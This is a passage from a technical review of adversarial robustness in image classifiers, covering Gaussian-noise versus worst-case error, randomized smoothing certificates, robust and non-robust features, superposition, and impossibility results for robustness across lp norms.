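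Fawzi and colleagues also consider an attacker who can choose any perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace. The weight vector's projection onto the subspace has about m/d of the vector's squared length, so the shortest successful perturbation is about √(d/m) times as long as the unrestricted one. If m is 1% of d, the perturbation needs to be only ten times as long. In one demonstration, they built a subspace from the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at many positions and sizes. It had one dimension for every 228 in the image. Adding a combination of these words too faint to see made the network label the picture a pineapple.

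For a neural network, these ratios depend on how sharply the boundary curves. A random perturbation travels about √d · r to reach a flat boundary at distance r, mostly parallel to the boundary. Over that distance, a boundary with radius of curvature ρ bends away from a flat one by about d·r²/(2ρ), which is small compared with r only if ρ is much larger than d·r/2. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the √(d/m) rule holds, up to constants, if ρ is at least 5(d/m)·r times a constant no smaller than 1. For purely random noise on a CIFAR-10 image, this condition requires the radius of curvature to be at least 15,000 times the distance to the boundary.

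They tested the rule on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 images each and subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions. The average ratio was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. The evidence that the boundaries are flat is weaker. Curvature in thousands of dimensions is hard to measure, so they drew two-dimensional sections of the boundary, which looked almost straight except where the boundaries of different classes met. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) objects that methods which examine one or two dimensions at a time leave the high-dimensional shape unknown.

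### Why noise determines the ℓ2 distance but not the ℓ∞ distance

The error that Gaussian noise causes in a linear classifier depends on ‖w‖₂, whereas the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 distances to the boundary depend on the dual norms, ‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖∞ respectively. Two classifiers can therefore have the same error under noise but differ greatly in these distances. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the table shows two extremes for a CIFAR-10 image on which a classifier has 1% error at σ = 0.1.

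| Weights | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one pixel value | 0.23 | 0.23 (59/255) | 0.23 |
| Equal on all 3,072 values | 0.23 | 0.0042 (1.1/255) | 12.9 |

Moving from the second row to the first multiplies the ℓ∞ distance by 55 and divides the ℓ1 distance by 55, but testing with Gaussian noise would not reveal either change.

Changing the noise to match the norm does not restore the link. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, draw noise uniformly from an ℓp ball and find the radius at which a small, fixed share of draws changes the label. For a linear classifier, they prove that this radius exceeds the worst-case radius in the same norm by a factor of order

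d^(1/p) · ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖₂, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For ℓ2, the factor is √d for any weights. For ℓ∞, it is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is 1 if the classifier uses a single pixel value and √d if it uses all of them equally. With one pixel value, the problem is one-dimensional, so random noise does about as much damage as an attacker. If the weights point in a random direction, the factor is about 0.8√d for ℓ∞ and about √(2d·ln d) for ℓ1.

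The result also holds for networks whose boundary near an image fits between two parallel planes, if w is replaced by the gradient at the nearest boundary point. To check this, Franceschi and colleagues took the formula for random weights and fitted one constant on a linear MNIST classifier. With the same constant, the formula closely predicted how much noise the ImageNet network VGG-19 could withstand for every ℓp norm they tested. This suggests that VGG-19's gradients are spread over many pixels, as random directions are. A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks may well differ, since such training favours sparse weights in the linear model.

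Noise can also be stronger in some directions than in others. If its covariance matrix Σ is scaled so that the diagonal sums to 1, the factor is ‖w‖₂/‖√Σ w‖₂, so noise does the most damage when it is concentrated along directions the classifier relies on. Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to nearly white pixels and predicted a factor between ½√d and 2√d. Most images fell roughly within this range, but some with many white pixels withstood more noise than predicted. White pixels often belong to the background, so their position is not random relative to what the network uses.

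### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

Among all plane figures with a given area, the disc has the shortest perimeter. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is a similar statement about probability: among all sets that a Gaussian variable hits with a given probability, a half-space has the smallest surrounding margin. Let E be the error set of any classifier, and let μ, below 50%, be the share of noisy copies of x that fall in E. Then for every distance t, the share of noisy copies within t of an error is at least

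Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ).

This share reaches one half at t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which is the same distance as for a half-space. With 1% error at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47. The inequality holds for any classifier, so no training method or architecture can exceed these limits without making fewer errors in noise.

The inequality does not bound the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. A classifier could err only on images more than 5.71 away from the clean image x. In 3,072 dimensions with σ = 0.1, the length of the noise averages about 5.54 with a standard deviation of 0.07, so about 1% of noisy copies are errors. A typical noisy copy is then 0.17 from an error, which satisfies the inequality, but the clean image is 5.71 from one, about 25 times as far as the half-space formula predicts. The formula can also overestimate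 the distance, because a tiny region of errors next to the clean image adds almost nothing to the error rate under noise. Applying the formula to clean images therefore requires evidence that the boundary is nearly flat.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, prove a bound for clean images by assuming that the images themselves are spread out. Pixel values between 0 and 1 place every image in a cube of side 1. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches in this cube, where a uniform distribution has density 1. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class, then at least

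1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

of the class's images are either misclassified or have an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε. For U = 1 and ε = 1 this is more than 99.9%. But real images probably fill a minute part of the cube. If a class occupied a share of 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the volume, U would be at least 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and the bound would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 19. The cube for CIFAR-10 images has a diagonal of only 55.

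The same expression applies to ℓ∞ attacks, but only radii below 1 are meaningful for them, so the guarantee is usually uninformative. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than its dimension. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes a later proof that adversarial examples are avoidable only if the volume each class occupies shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. Real images may meet this condition, because they may lie near a surface of much lower dimension. Zhao doubts that high-dimensional geometry alone explains adversarial examples in practice.

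### Turning accuracy under noise into a guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use the half-space formula in reverse. They take any base classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g from it. To label an image, g applies f to many noisy copies and returns the most frequent answer. If f gives the right answer on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half, then in a two-class problem no perturbation of ℓ2 length below

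R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the label that g assigns.

The proof finds the base classifier that loses the most accuracy under a shift δ, among those that classify a share p of the copies correctly before the shift. By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about telling two distributions apart, this worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. After the shift, its share of correct answers is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which is above one half when ‖δ‖₂ is below R. With more than two classes, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p′)), where p′ is the share of the runner-up class.

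At σ = 0.5, a base classifier that is right on 90% of noisy copies of an image gives a guaranteed radius of 0.64, and one that is right on 99% gives 1.16. This guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier g. The base classifier f may have an adversarial example much closer to the image, but g takes a majority vote over noisy copies, so one misclassified copy does not change its output.

Computing p exactly is impossible for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies of the image, with a 0.1% risk that the certified radius is too large. Even if every copy receives the same label, the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, smoothing with σ = 0.25 certified correct labels for 49% of test images at radius 0.5, and ordinary accuracy was 67%. At radius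 3, the best choice was σ = 1, which certified 12% and lowered ordinary accuracy to 44%.

For a linear classifier, smoothing changes no labels, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. For other classifiers, the certified radius can be smaller than the true distance. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that two base classifiers with the same share p receive the same worst-case bound, however different their boundaries are. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) notes that smoothing averages away small islands of error, but that for non-linear classifiers the noise needed to remove them also introduces many new errors.

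Cohen and colleagues also show that p alone cannot give a better guarantee. For every perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same accuracy in noise whose smoothed version fails on that perturbation. The certified radius shrinks to R/√d when converted to ℓ∞, and accuracy in Gaussian noise alone cannot certify a larger one. For an ImageNet picture with 224 × 224 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.33/255, about a third of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file.

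### How closely trained networks follow the formula

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula on clean images with five networks. Three were trained on CIFAR-10 (one ordinarily, one with Gaussian noise, and one against attacks) and two on ImageNet (one ordinarily and one with noise). For each test image, they found the noise level σ that caused 1% error and used a gradient-based attack to estimate the distance r to the nearest error. Under the formula, r should equal 2.33σ, and most images were close to this line. The plotted values were medians over groups of 50 images, so individual images varied more than the plots suggest.

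The error rate for one wrong class can be used to estimate the distance to the boundary with that class, but another class's boundary may be nearer. In one ImageNet example, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack free to choose any class found an error at 0.024, where the network labelled the image an indri, a kind of lemur.

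Noise training and adversarial training both increased σ and r on average. Noise training had the larger effect on σ, and adversarial training had the larger effect on r. The adversarially trained network was furthest from the line, with its nearest errors farther away than its error rate in noise predicted.

Ford and colleagues also compared the networks with the isoperimetric limit by attacking 1,000 noisy copies of each image. In all five networks, the median distance from a noisy copy to an error was close to the largest the inequality allows. A network at this limit can increase this distance only by making fewer errors in noise. On CIFAR-10, most of the increase from adversarial training came from this reduction in errors.

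This suggested that measuring a defence's accuracy in Gaussian noise could be a quick test for gradient masking. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing of the input, and none improved accuracy in the noise. Because the test relies only on the link between small perturbations and noise, it would not reveal other kinds of damage, such as the large losses under fog and low contrast that both noise training and adversarial training caused.

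An MNIST network shows that the test can also mislead. Adversarial training had made it robust to small ℓ∞ changes, but it did worse in noise than an ordinary network:

| MNIST network | Clean | Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | Pepper noise, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 96.9% | 81.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 98.4% | 78.2% | 27.5% |

Ford and colleagues attribute the result to thresholding. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a network can begin by rounding each value to 0 or 1. In an idealised case where every pixel is exactly 0 or 1 and the threshold is 0.5, no ℓ∞ change below 0.5 has any effect after rounding. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 flips each pixel with a probability of 4.8%, or about 37 of an image's 784 pixels. Rounding makes the network far from linear, so the half-space formula no longer applies. Here the defence increased ℓ∞ robustness but reduced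 robustness to noise, so a test with Gaussian noise would have wrongly rejected it.

### Random and worst-case error in recent work

The gap between random and worst-case error is just as clear in newer networks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 229 trained models on both kinds of error. It uses uniform noise, which changes each pixel value by a random amount up to a fixed radius. The table gives its results for one CIFAR-10 architecture. The noise columns count only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

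| Training | Clean | Noise, radius 0.03 | Noise, radius 0.12 | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |

The linear model explains how a classifier can be 99% accurate under noise and 0% accurate under attack. Uniform noise of radius 0.03 has a standard deviation of 0.017 in each coordinate. If a classifier with weights in a random direction just withstands an ℓ∞ attack of radius 0.03, the 0.8√d rule puts its boundary at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.33, or 77 standard deviations of the noise. If the boundary were ten times closer, the noise would still cause practically no errors, but the attack would succeed easily. Noise of the same radius as the attack is therefore far too weak to test whether the attack will work.

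Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training usually also makes a network robust to noise, whereas training on noise does not make it robust to attacks. The first claim depends on leaving out the images that a network misclassifies even without noise. Multiplying the reported robustness by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all test images that a network classifies correctly in noise. At radius 0.03, this share is 93% for ordinary training and 84% for adversarial training. At radius 0.12, it is 45% for ordinary training and 80% for adversarial training. Training with Gaussian noise also reaches about 80% at that radius and keeps a clean accuracy of 93.3%. Adversarial training therefore helps against strong noise, but it lowers clean accuracy more than noise training does.

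Noise training can also protect against attacks if the attacks are small relative to the noise and data are plentiful. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, generated 66 million images of curves and trained networks to decide whether each curve crosses itself. An ordinary network had an accuracy of 98.75% on clean images and 12.86% under ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.15. Training with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.08 raised accuracy under attack to 92.84%. This is plausible given the half-space formula, because the attack radius is less than two standard deviations of the noise, so an image withstands the attack if its error rate in noise is below 3%.

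The protection weakened somewhat at higher resolution. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of the images, and doubled the attack radius to keep the average change per pixel the same, accuracy under attack fell to 88.52%. They expect larger images to need even more data, because the volume that the noise fills grows so quickly.

On real images, a shortage of data can limit robustness even to random noise. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ = 0.15, and it reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that in some problems worst-case robustness, which covers every perturbation, can require arbitrarily many examples, even though a learner can become robust to all but a tiny share of perturbations with no more examples than ordinary learning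 needs.

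## What makes a feature robust, and robust to what?

A feature is any number that a classifier can compute from its input, such as the value of one pixel, the average of a thousand pixels, or a score for how furry an animal looks. Some features predict the label well on ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make them useless or even make them indicate the wrong label. Which features fail depends on the perturbation set, so a classifier that relies on features robust to one set may have little protection against another.

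### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a simple data model that later papers have built on. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1. Tramèr and Boneh set η = α/√d for a constant α, so each weak feature becomes less informative as d grows, but the weak features together stay just as informative.

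With p₀ = 0.95, d = 10,000 and α = 3, η is 0.03. The sign of x₀ is right 95% of the time, and the sign of a single weak feature only 51.2%. But the average of the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for clean accuracy will therefore rely heavily on the weak features.

An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from yη to −yη. The weak features then have the same distribution as in the other class, and the sign of their average is right only 0.1% of the time. The same attacker can lower x₀ from 1 only to 0.94, which leaves its sign unchanged.

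Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can combine very high clean accuracy with robustness to this attack. A classifier with clean error δ has accuracy of at most δ·p₀/(1 − p₀) under attack. With p₀ = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

This happens because an attacked example can be indistinguishable from a clean one of the other class. Suppose y = +1 and x₀ is correct. After the attacker shifts the weak features, the example looks just like a clean example with y = −1 and a wrong x₀. Such clean examples make up 5% of their class, so a classifier with 1% clean error can misclassify only about a fifth of them. It therefore misclassifies about four-fifths of the attacked examples as −1.

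This trade-off follows from the data distribution itself, so more training data cannot remove it. The training method still matters. For a support vector machine with weights of length 1, Tsipras and colleagues show that ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% under attack, provided that α is at least 4 and p₀ is at most 0.975. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, as in the earlier 100-dimensional example, and accuracy is p₀ with or without an attack.

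A linear classifier on MNIST behaved similarly. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label. When Tsipras and colleagues kept only the better-correlated pixels, ordinary training alone produced a robust classifier. Adding more pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

### The same feature under different attacks

The strong feature is robust only because the attacker uses ℓ∞ perturbations. An attacker with an ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget of 2 can use it all on x₀ and reverse its sign every time. The weak features resist the ℓ1 attack because their sum averages 300 in the correct direction and the attacker can change it by only 2. For the numbers above, the table compares the accuracy of a classifier that uses only x₀ with that of one that uses only the sum of the weak features.

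| Feature used | Clean | ℓ∞, radius 0.06 | ℓ2, radius 2 | ℓ1, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 95% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Sum of weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 84.1% | 99.9% |

Tramèr and Boneh use this reversal to prove an impossibility theorem for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. For ℓ2 attacks, the ranking depends on α, because the average distance to the boundary is 1 for x₀ and α for the weak features.

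Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, build the perturbation set into their definition of a robust feature. They scale each feature f to have mean 0 and variance 1, and measure its usefulness by its correlation with the label, E[y·f(x)]. Its robust usefulness is the same quantity after the worst perturbation in a set S:

E[ min over δ in S of y·f(x + δ) ].

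A feature is robust if its correlation with the label stays positive under attack. A useful non-robust feature correlates with the label on clean inputs, but an attack removes or reverses that correlation.

For linear features the definition reduces to the dual norm. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, takes f(x) = a·x/s, where s is the standard deviation of a·x, and shows that its robust usefulness against perturbations of size ε is

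E[y·f(x)] − ε‖a‖*/s.

In the example above, x₀ and the sum of the weak features are each robust to one attack but not the other. The usefulness of x₀ falls from 0.90 to 0.84 under the ℓ∞ attack and to −1.10 under the ℓ1 attack. The usefulness of the sum falls from 0.95 to −0.95 under the ℓ∞ attack, but only to 0.94 under the ℓ1 attack.

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because people choose perturbation sets to contain changes that they would not notice or care about, while ordinary training treats every predictive feature alike. Even a robust feature may not be one that people want a classifier to use. A blue background, for example, could remain predictive under every small perturbation and still only correlate with aeroplanes.

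### Gaussian data with unequal variances

The model of Tsipras and colleagues separates strong and weak features by design. A similar division appears in Gaussian data when some directions vary much less than others. Let the two classes have means μ and −μ and a common covariance matrix Σ. The most accurate classifier on clean inputs has weights w = Σ⁻¹μ. If the features are independent, each weight is the feature's mean divided by its variance, so a feature with a small mean can receive a large weight if its variance is even smaller.

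The best classifier under ℓ2 attacks of radius ε has weights

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ satisfies τ‖w‖₂ = ε.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that, if ε < ‖μ‖₂, no classifier, linear or not, has a lower adversarial error than the linear classifier with weights w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ = ε/‖w‖₂. The formula is easy to derive among linear classifiers, whose adversarial error is Φ((ε‖w‖₂ − w·μ)/√(wᵀΣw)). Setting the derivative to zero and choosing a convenient length for w gives Σw + (ε/‖w‖₂)w = μ, which rearranges to the formula.

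Adding τ to every variance matters most for features with small variance. For example, two independent features could have means 1 and 0.2 and variances 1 and 0.01. Used alone, the second feature is the better predictor, with an error of 2.3% compared with 15.9% for the first. But an attacker can cancel its mean with a shift of only 0.2. With τ = 1, the formula gives an attack radius of 0.54. The last column shows the effect of adding Gaussian noise with σ = 1 to each feature instead of an attack.

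| Classifier | Weights | Clean error | ℓ2 attack, radius 0.54 | Gaussian noise, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on clean inputs | (1, 20) | 1.3% | 99.5% | 40.2% |
| Best under attack | (0.50, 0.20) | 14.0% | 30.8% | 23.1% |
| First feature only | (1, 0) | 15.9% | 32.2% | 24.0% |

The robust classifier loses most of the accuracy that the second feature adds on clean inputs. Its clean error is more than ten times as high, and it still makes many errors under attack because the first feature is a mediocre predictor.

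Σ + τI is also the covariance of the data after adding independent Gaussian noise of variance τ to every feature, so the classifier that is best under the ℓ2 attack is also best under that noise. Ilyas and colleagues similarly expect noise in training to weaken non-robust features the most. This match is specific to ℓ2. Under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.2 or more, the best linear classifier gives the second feature zero weight.

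Ilyas and colleagues analyse a related problem, in which the learner fits a mean and a covariance to the data by maximum likelihood. Under ℓ2 attacks, the learner still recovers the true mean, but the learned covariance moves towards the identity matrix as the attack radius grows. They show that, for a fixed total variance, attacks do the least damage when all directions have equal variance. In their terms, a non-robust feature is a direction in which a perturbation with a small ℓ2 norm is large relative to the spread of the data.

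### Whether adversarial training finds the robust weights

Training may not reach the best weights even when there is a formula for them. Kumano studies whether it does in a linear transformer, a simplified version of the architecture behind language models. The model receives labelled clean examples from a task it has not seen, followed by one input to classify, and must infer the task from the examples without changing its parameters. All tasks share μ and Σ, but each applies its own random rotation to the inputs. During training, an attacker perturbs the input to be classified.

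For a two-layer model, Kumano proves that, under mild conditions, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the adversarial loss yields a predictor with the lowest possible adversarial error on new tasks. Ordinary training does not reach this error even with unlimited tasks and examples. The general theory requires at least one layer for each distinct variance among the directions in which the class means differ, so at least two in the example above.

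This shows that a model can learn during training to rely less on non-robust features and carry that over to new tasks. But the model's prediction is a linear function of the input it classifies, so the theorem covers only how the model weights existing directions in that input. It does not cover the new, non-linear features that ordinary two-layer ReLU networks can also build.

### Two experiments with altered training images

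Ilyas and colleagues claim that standard image datasets contain many useful non-robust features, and that networks are vulnerable because they learn these features. To test this, they changed the training images but not the training method.

Ilyas et al. tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They first trained a network to resist ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5. For each training image, they then picked a second image at random and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to the first. They gave the altered image the first image's label. Anything left over from the second image was unrelated to that label, so in principle only features that the robust network used could predict the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network. Finally, they trained new networks on each altered dataset in the ordinary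 way and tested them on unaltered images.

| Training | Clean | ℓ2, radius 0.25 | ℓ2, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images built with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images built with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training can therefore produce a fairly robust network when given suitable images, so the training method alone does not explain the vulnerability. However, creating those images required adversarial training, and the new network was less robust than the adversarially trained one. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this gap partly to differences between the altered and original images, and partly to robustness that held on the training images but not on new ones.

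The other experiment kept only the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each image, within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, these images are mislabelled, and a picture of a cat might carry the label "dog". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

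When they chose the wrong class at random, the new network reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. In a stricter version, they always chose the next class on the list. The visible content of the training images was then consistently paired with the wrong class, so a network that relied on it would get almost every test image wrong. The new network still reached 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes and a radius of 3, accuracy was 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% in the stricter version. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the correct class in unaltered images.

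This could also explain why an attack on one network often works on another, since networks trained on similar data may learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the strict version of the mislabelled images. The architectures that learned more from these images were easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the original network.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

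The online journal Distill published six comments on these experiments. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, each reproduced the experiment with mislabelled images. Their objections concern how to interpret its result.

An attack may slightly strengthen robust features of the target class as well as non-robust ones. If the labels are random, a network could learn from even this faint signal. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on ten features known to be robust within an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. After training on the random-label dataset, it classified 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly. Robust features could therefore account for a substantial part of the 63.3%, and 23.5% is only a lower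 limit on what they can contribute. On the strict version the same classifier reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the network's accuracy on that version is much stronger evidence for non-robust features.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructed adversarial examples that contain almost no useful features. The attack pushed one network towards the wrong class while ensuring that ten others still classified the image correctly. With an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, it fooled the original network 98.6% of the time but made a newly trained network choose the same wrong class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. Nakkiran then repeated the strict experiment with both kinds of example. Training on the ordinary ones gave 23.7% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, and training on the new ones gave 2.5%.

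A model can be vulnerable even when the data contain no fragile pattern. Nakkiran generated images that were entirely black or entirely white, apart from slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. With pixel values of about −1 for black and +1 for white, a simple linear classifier withstands any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.9. But after a neural network was trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, a perturbation of 0.01 could fool it on almost every test image. The same network was robust after its first pass through the data, and became vulnerable later as it bent its decision boundary around the mislabelled examples.

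In reply, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) say in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they meant only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing overfitting and other defects would not remove the problem. The evidence supports this weaker claim, but it does not show what share of a network's vulnerability comes from each source, which evidently depends on how the attack searches.

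Nakkiran objects that the formal definition depends on which functions a classifier can learn as well as on the data, because any robust feature has an equally useful non-robust counterpart. Suppose one corner pixel is black in every image of a dataset. Adding 100 times that pixel's value to a robust feature changes nothing on real images, so the new feature is just as useful. But changing the corner pixel by 0.01 now moves the feature by 1, and the definition may count the new feature as non-robust. Goh reaches a similar conclusion by mixing a robust useful feature with a non-robust useless one.

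Ilyas and colleagues accept the point about the definition but argue that such mixtures cannot explain the strict experiment. An attack on a mixed feature would change only its useless part. The useful part would still match the visible content, which is paired with the wrong label in training, so a network that learned the feature would fail on ordinary images.

### Features in superposition

Another explanation for the weakness is how a network stores its features. A layer with 20 units can hold at most 20 mutually perpendicular directions. If it represents 100 features, some of their directions must overlap, so activating one feature partly activates others. Researchers call this superposition. It causes little trouble on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many features whose small effects on one target add up.

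Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When fewer features were active at a time, the networks stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable. But vulnerability dipped where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Adversarial training reduced the number of stored features.

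In real image networks, Gorton and Lewis could test whether training against attacks reduces superposition, but not whether superposition causes vulnerability, because they had no way to change superposition directly. They compared ImageNet networks trained against ℓ2 attacks of different sizes, using sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The activity of the more robust networks was easier to rebuild, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

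Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predict the attacks themselves. Their small network multiplies the input by a matrix W to get a short list of numbers h, and scores each class c by v_c·h. The most effective ℓ2 perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k points along

Wᵀ(v_k − v_j).

If other class directions overlap with v_k − v_j, the attack also changes inputs that belong to those unrelated classes. A standard attack found perturbations almost parallel to the predicted ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When h had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network stored the classes in perpendicular directions and all 1,000 attack attempts failed. Attacks also transferred better between networks that arranged their class directions similarly. They transferred 98% of the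 time when correlations in the data forced the same arrangement on every network, and 5% of the time when the data did not constrain it.

This small network is linear, so Wᵀ(v_k − v_j) serves as the weight vector w in the dual-norm formula. Superposition helps explain why a network has the weights it does. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the data and the perturbation set, while Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with.

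To test larger networks, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. They also compared accuracy under attack with accuracy on 15 common corruptions.

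| Dimensions before the output | Clean | Common corruptions | ℓ∞ attack, radius 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Corruption accuracy rises with clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack barely changes. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability is not just a result of limited capacity, since limited capacity should have affected both measures. The table does show that one kind of robustness can change without the other. Accuracy on corrupted images stays at 85% to 87% of clean accuracy at every network width, but accuracy under attack falls from 20% of clean accuracy in the narrowest network to 15% in the widest.

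That fall weakens the case for superposition as the main cause of these attacks. Widening the layer from two to ten dimensions reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12 but hardly made the network more robust. Overlap in the last layer therefore cannot explain most of the successful attacks on the widest network. Superposition in earlier layers might, but testing that requires a way to identify the features stored there. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, because an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation.

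## When must robustness to one norm cost robustness to another?

In the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, the strong feature x₀ withstands small ℓ∞ attacks, and the sum of the weak features withstands small ℓ1 attacks. Although a classifier has access to both, Tramèr and Boneh prove that at certain radii no classifier can resist both attacks, however complex it is and however much data it learns from.

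### The same input with two correct answers

The theorem sets the ℓ∞ radius to 2η and the ℓ1 radius to 2. Then every classifier f satisfies

½R(f; S∞) + ½R(f; S₁) ≥ ½.

No classifier has an average adversarial error below ½, the error of guessing, so the two perturbation sets are mutually exclusive. A classifier that always answers +1 matches this bound, with an error of exactly ½ against each set. Union error is never lower than average error, so it is also at least ½.

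The proof needs only one perturbation from each set. The ℓ∞ perturbation r∞ leaves x₀ unchanged and subtracts 2yη from every weak feature, which moves their means from yη to −yη. The ℓ1 perturbation r₁ leaves the weak features unchanged and replaces x₀ with −x₀, a change with ℓ1 norm 2.

When r∞ is applied to an example with y = +1, the strong feature x₀ still favours +1, but the weak features now favour −1. When r₁ is applied to an example with y = −1, the weak features still favour −1, but x₀ now favours +1. Because x₀ and the weak features are independent given the label, these two perturbed examples have exactly the same distribution, even though their correct labels are opposite.

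Let a be the share of such examples that f labels +1. It is right on that share when they come from r∞ and wrong on the same share when they come from r₁. Let b be the share that f labels +1 in the mirror-image case, where x₀ favours −1 and the weak features favour +1. Then

accuracy under r∞ = ½(1 + a − b),
accuracy under r₁ = ½(1 − a + b),

and the two add up to 1. An attacker who searches the whole of each set does at least as much damage, so the two accuracies under attack add up to at most 1.

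With α = 2, d = 10,000 and p₀ = 0.95, η is 0.02 and the ℓ∞ radius is 0.04. The table shows the accuracy tradeoff for each of three classifiers.

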